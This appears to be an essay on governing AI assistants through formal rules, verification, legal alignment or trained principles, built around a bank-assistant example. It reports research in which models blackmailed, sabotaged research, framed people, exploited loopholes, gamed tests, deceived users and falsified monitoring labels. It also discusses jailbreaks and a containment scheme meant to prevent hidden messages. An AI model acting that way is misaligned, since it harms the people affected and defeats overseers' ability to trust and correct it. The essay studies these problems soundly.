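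Schneier's *AIs Hacking the Law* (November 2026) drew attention to researchers who had used language models to find many loopholes in German law that they believe were previously unrecorded. The researchers say courts stop most such tricks by interpreting the law. A gate that enforces R2 can't interpret the rule, so it will approve the transfers to all ten of the fraudster's accounts because the formal rule permits each transfer.

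### Caution, escalation, marking and revision

One response is to block whenever there is doubt, which is sensible for a marketing email because it can wait. Under R1, though, this could withhold a customer's address from an ambulance crew. Amer and colleagues argue that excessive blocking may be harmful, because a blocked message may contain a warning or a remedy. A filter might also suppress the complaint that would have revealed its defect. They present these as possibilities, without evidence of how often they happen.

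The bank could instead send doubtful cases to a person. In the example, the classifier flags about 246 messages a day, which would take one reviewer about eight hours at two minutes each. Since most are innocent, the reviewer may start approving them without reading. Amer and colleagues add that a reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to refuse. The bank can reduce the reviewer's workload by settling clear cases with rules. If it puts the emergency services on the approved list, for example, nobody has to judge the ambulance message while the customer waits.

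Escalation works better if the formal rules show where they depend on judgement. The coders who worked with Witt and colleagues put an asterisk in the description of each vague predicate and noted what a person should consult, such as court decisions. The team also suggests names like `potentialCopyrightInfringement` to show that the program's conclusion is provisional. This takes little effort and helps an auditor. But coders can mark only the terms they recognise as doubtful, and in the bankruptcy experiment none of the teams without a law student recognised "undue hardship" as one. Even careful coders would probably leave "vehicle" unmarked until they met a case they hadn't foreseen, such as a toy car.

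The bank can also revise its rules after each dispute. Hart thought that deciding about the toy car settles that case and makes the rule's aim more definite. Kolt and colleagues describe early research that applies the same idea to AI systems by collecting past decisions to guide the systems in new cases. If the bank decides that the email about the yellow house did contain personal data, it can record the reason and add a rule about messages that reveal when a home is empty.

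Revision works less well against someone who is looking for gaps. In the study by Liu and colleagues, new loopholes kept appearing over 100 rounds of training, although the system banned each one it detected. Many bans covered a plan's wording rather than how it worked, so the model could obey them and continue the same scheme. When the researchers asked the model to review its own loopholes, it recognised only 37% as exploitative. A language model wrote these bans. People who understand a rule's purpose might write better ones, but the study did not test this.

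If the bank banned payments to the fraudster's ten accounts, he would just open others. A daily limit on the total of all transfers would close the loophole, but it would also stop some customers from paying a deposit on a flat, so the bank would need another exception. Revision also always comes too late for the customer whose case prompted it, since a new rule can't take back the email to the builder.

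## Formal rules or written principles for general-purpose AI

The bank can revise R1 to R4 after each dispute because its assistant handles only a few kinds of task. A general-purpose AI model may also write software, answer medical questions and negotiate purchases, and nobody could draft a rule in advance for every situation it will meet. Researchers disagree about how much of such a model's conduct formal rules could govern. The most ambitious proposal is to prove that a system's effects on the world will stay within agreed limits. More modest proposals are to formalise only part of the law, to have AI systems follow the law as written, or to train them on principles in plain English.

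### Proving that a system is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests can find dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out. For example, users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of testing. A guarantee would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs change its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable changes. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

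Checking R2 requires no world model, because R2 limits the transfer itself. A rule that no payment may leave a customer unable to pay her rent depends on what happens after the transfer, so a program checking it would need a model of her income, her bills, and what she might do if she ran short.

The specification is hardest to write for systems that can talk about anything. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to determine what a model believes. People also disagree about whether some outcomes count as harm.

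A drafter can replace "harm" with something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints. But a measure that tracks harm in ordinary use may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a chatbot could reduce complaints by persuading people not to complain.

### Proofs about a model of the world

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers could guarantee that the software would run as designed, but not that the craft would land, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software.

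*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, argues that a model can be right without being exact. Dickson thinks nobody could predict how dangerous a virus is without simulating a whole human body. The co-author answers that a guarantee needs much less, because a program could check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and approve the virus only if no pair could let it into a cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but the co-author accepts false alarms in order to never approve something dangerous.

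The same method is harder to apply to people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour and requiring the system to be safe whatever people do within it. That keeps the model readable, but if the range is wide enough to be realistic, few plans may be provably safe. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. Even if that is true, people may not be able to audit them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area but describes such world models as still challenging to construct.

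A guarantee can also include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε in each of *n* steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. The co-author therefore suggests approving a system for a short period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves the next period. This still requires estimating how often the model is wrong about a world that the AI system is changing.

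The two sides disagree less about general-purpose systems than they appear to. Dickson writes that nobody should expect a chatbot to come with a proof that it will never misinform. The co-author also considers the approach unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. The approach suits power grids and supply chains better, since scientists understand them well and a specification can list the states to avoid.

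### From a gatekeeper to a set of tools

Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the British research agency ARIA and first directed by Dalrymple, is the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice. When it began in 2024, one of its aims was to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a formal specification.

The programme had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for this work, but Dalrymple later cancelled the competition because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would instead build general tools for mathematical proof and auditing. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems.

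His successor, Nora Ammann, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The £18 million meant for specialised models now goes to the tools, and cybersecurity comes first among the applications. She thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She also expects that as AI systems take over the work of finding proofs, most of the remaining risk will lie in the specifications and assumptions, which people must still audit. Part of the programme is therefore to find ways to show auditors edge cases and hidden assumptions. If people judge these specifications as badly as they judged the rules in the capture-the-flag games, making proofs easier to find won't help much.

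Dalrymple now thinks it is too late for the original plan to prevent dangerous AI. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Alignment with Awakening*, he blames politics and competition between states more than technology. He still thinks engineers could safely contain a very capable system if they gave it only problems with one correct answer. For example, they might ask for a face mask design and add about 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design qualified. The system could then only give that design or refuse, so it could not hide a message or a flaw in its choice among equally good answers. Dalrymple guesses that such tasks produce 5% to 12% of GDP. Even on this estimate, the guarantee would not cover most of what people want from general-purpose AI.

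Dalrymple has also become more optimistic about AI systems without proofs. In *Dialogue*, a conversation with Gabriel Alfour from January 2026, he argues that recent language models have learned what it means to be good, and that this makes alignment much easier than he had thought. Alfour disagrees, partly because models regularly try to deceive him and give contradictory answers to moral questions. Dalrymple agrees that they often deceive users, but says that talking to models restored his confidence. His experience is weak evidence for anyone else, although it is notable that a leading advocate of formal guarantees now expects so much from training.

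### Formalising only part of the law

Wiles argues more narrowly that we should formalise only law that both *can* be formalised and *should* be executable. He thinks executable rules are warranted for safety-critical machines but not for disputes over artistic expression. He considers tax, financial regulation, data protection and the operation of machines suitable, but not constitutional interpretation. In his view, past court decisions are better treated as data to reason from than as code to run, and words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" are hard to formalise because their drafters meant them to be.

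Wiles separates governance, which concerns the rules that someone will enforce, from ethics, which concerns what people should do. This separation avoids the need for a formal definition of harm. To show why he separates them, he gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of robotics, which forbids robots to injure people or let them come to harm. GPT-4 found three ways around it: counting only physical injury as harm, pointing to situations in which every option hurts someone, and preventing a small harm now at the cost of a larger one later.

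His division of the law is probably too coarse. He classes data protection as suitable, but the case of the email about the yellow house depended on what counts as personal data, the most basic term in that law. The same statute can contain a 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach, which is easy to formalise, and a duty to use "appropriate" security, which is not. Drafters would have to apply his two tests to each clause, and often to each condition within a clause.

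### Following the law as written

Kolt and colleagues would leave the law in English and design AI systems to follow it, an approach they call legal alignment. A system would obey the rules that would apply if it were a person, whether or not they legally bind software. For example, an agent that markets a product would not make fraudulent claims. A California law on advanced AI uses a similar test when it refers to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

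Developers would still have to choose whose law applies, since an agent may run on a server in one country for a user in another and affect people in a third. Developers would also have to choose a method of interpretation, because a judge who keeps to the wording of a statute and one who looks to its purpose can reach different results.

The law also offers methods for cases that nobody foresaw, such as comparing a new case with earlier decisions. In his 2022 "law-informed" approach, John Nay compared developers to the parties to a contract and suggested that they borrow lawyers' tools for unforeseen cases, including broad standards. Kolt and colleagues doubted that the AI systems of early 2026 could do the moral reasoning that some of these methods require, but expected the systems to improve.

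Some legal relationships could also serve as models. Under agency law, which governs people who act for others, an agent has limited authority and must sometimes ask for clarification before acting. An AI agent could have the same duty when an instruction is unclear.

This approach can use words such as "reasonable" without defining them first. But it lacks the certainty of a formal rule, because a model has to interpret the law and may do it badly. Kolt and colleagues also call the law only a "lower bound" for good conduct, so a system could obey the law and still cause harm.

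### Training on written principles

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already train their models on constitutions and model specs, which can cover harm that is legal. Some systems also look up the principles in these documents and reason about them before answering. But the principles are as open to interpretation as any other text. Kolt and colleagues cite 2025 work by He and others that applies methods of statutory interpretation to ambiguities in Anthropic's principles.

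Even a clear principle is useful only if training makes the model act on it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic. They placed the company's models in fictional situations where an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved:

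| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the assistant also explains its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much text of that kind | About 1% |
| Advice to people about their own ethical dilemmas, with 1/28 as much text | About 1% |

The advice examples worked even though they resembled the test much less than the other examples did. In the advice examples, a person faced the dilemma and the assistant only made suggestions, while in the test the model had to act. The most important step in preparing these examples was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without this step, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases.

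In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so this is good evidence that a model can apply written principles in situations its training didn't cover.

But good results on a test can also be misleading. When the researchers trained models on situations very similar to the test, the models did better on it but no better on separate audits of their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. An outside auditor who saw only the blackmail scores could have approved the model that behaved worse in those other situations.

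The study tested models that are now old in fictional scenarios, and even its best results are rates of misbehaviour, which do not prove that a model will behave well. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported cases in which newer frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI.

The co-author who defended guaranteed safe AI objects instead that it isn't clear how a constitution translates into a model's behaviour. Nobody can work out what Claude will do by reading Anthropic's principles, whereas a program can compute from R2 which transfers the gate will block.

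### A son with a power of attorney

The approaches differ most clearly when a request is formally lawful but harmful. Suppose an elderly woman has 90,000 euros in savings and lives in a care home that costs 3,000 euros a month. Her son has a valid power of attorney, which lets him manage her money. He tells the bank's assistant to pay him 1,000 euros every day as a gift from her. Each payment complies with R2 and R3, but within three months she can no longer pay for her care.

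| Approach | What it would check | Who could audit it | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | Whether the payments could leave her without care | Experts who can read the specification and the model of her finances | The specification measures the wrong thing, or the model omits a cost |
| Formalising part of the law | Whether the document is valid and allows gifts of this size | Lawyers who have learned to read the formal rules | The document sets no exact limit |
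| Legal alignment | Whether the son is meeting his legal duties to his mother | Lawyers, from the law and the assistant's stated reasons | The assistant misreads a duty or applies the wrong country's law |
| Principles used in training | Whether the request seems likely to harm her | Anyone can read the principles, but only tests show how the model applies them | The model behaves differently from how it did in the tests |

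A formal specification could require that her savings always cover a year of care, which is 36,000 euros. A program could enforce this without a definition of harm. But the son could take up to 54,000 euros. If he then moved her to a worse home that cost 2,000 euros a month, the required savings would fall to 24,000 euros and he could take 12,000 more. The specification would be satisfied throughout, although he had made her life worse to satisfy it.

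Wiles's approach works well if the document contains a number, such as a limit of 500 euros a year on gifts, because a formal rule can then block the first payment that exceeds it. If the document allows only "reasonable" gifts, a person has to decide which gifts qualify.

An assistant that follows the law as written could go further and ask what the money is for, or refer the request to the bank's staff, because in many countries someone with a power of attorney must act in the interests of the person who granted it. But developers would have to decide whom the assistant serves. Kolt and colleagues discuss a duty of loyalty under which an AI system acts in its user's best interests while avoiding wrongdoing. If the user is the son, loyalty to him favours making the payments, and only the requirement to avoid wrongdoing protects his mother.

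A model trained on written principles could object to the gifts even where the law allowed them, but it could be wrong to do so. The son may have paid for his mother's wheelchair and several months of care himself, and the two may have agreed that the "gifts" would repay him. Training can't supply that fact, so the assistant would have to ask.

### Exact limits on a few actions

Developers can combine approaches within one AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues describe specifications that are exact in their overall logic but use a trained neural network to decide whether a concept applies. R1 with a classifier for `personal_data` has this form. Dalrymple and colleagues also give the example of a self-driving car that follows a detailed, ranked set of rules in familiar conditions. A monitor checks whether those conditions still hold, and if they don't, a simpler backup system takes over and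 follows a smaller core of safety rules.

The agents that Yu and colleagues and Sankar and colleagues tested were also mixed designs. Each agent read a company's policy in English, and a gate checked its tool calls. The gates worked well in simulated customer service, where a few tools cause nearly all the damage, so the results are weaker evidence about an agent that can write and run any program.

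For the bank, a mixed design might work like this:

1. The gate enforces R2 and R3 and limits what anyone with a power of attorney can pay himself in a month.
2. Within those limits, the assistant follows written principles. It can question a request, refuse it or refer it to a person.
3. Nothing the assistant concludes can raise a limit. Only a member of staff can do that.

Under the third rule, the monthly limit and the assistant's judgment can each reduce the harm from a mistake in the other. If the son persuades the assistant that his mother wants to give him everything, he still can't get more than the monthly limit. If the limit is too generous, the assistant may still notice that something is wrong. The protection is weaker than it looks if the same story would fool both the assistant and the member of staff.

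The bank could also use exact rules to keep mistakes reversible. The co-author's reply to critics describes a controller design that lets an advanced AI system act only while a simple backup could still restore safety. The verifier then has to prove only that someone can recover from each action, not that the action is good. For example, the bank might wait three days before sending any large payment to a person with a power of attorney, so that staff could cancel it. "Cancellable for three days" is much easier to define than "harmless", but the delay helps only if someone looks at the payment during that time.

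Exact rules can't pick out every harmful action. The gate can limit payments because they all pass through one tool and contain an amount. But if the assistant talks a customer into a bad loan, it does so in ordinary sentences, and the bank has to rely on the model's training and on people who review the conversations. Wiles suggests that an AI system should treat whatever its rules don't permit as unauthorised. This is a sensible default for tools, since the bank can list the ones its assistant needs, but no one can list every sentence that a general-purpose assistant may write.

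Someone also has to decide which actions need an exact limit and how to define those actions. If the bank restricts only "gifts", the son can call his payments "expenses". If it restricts every payment to him, he has to wait for a member of staff to look at the receipt before he can recover the cost of the wheelchair.
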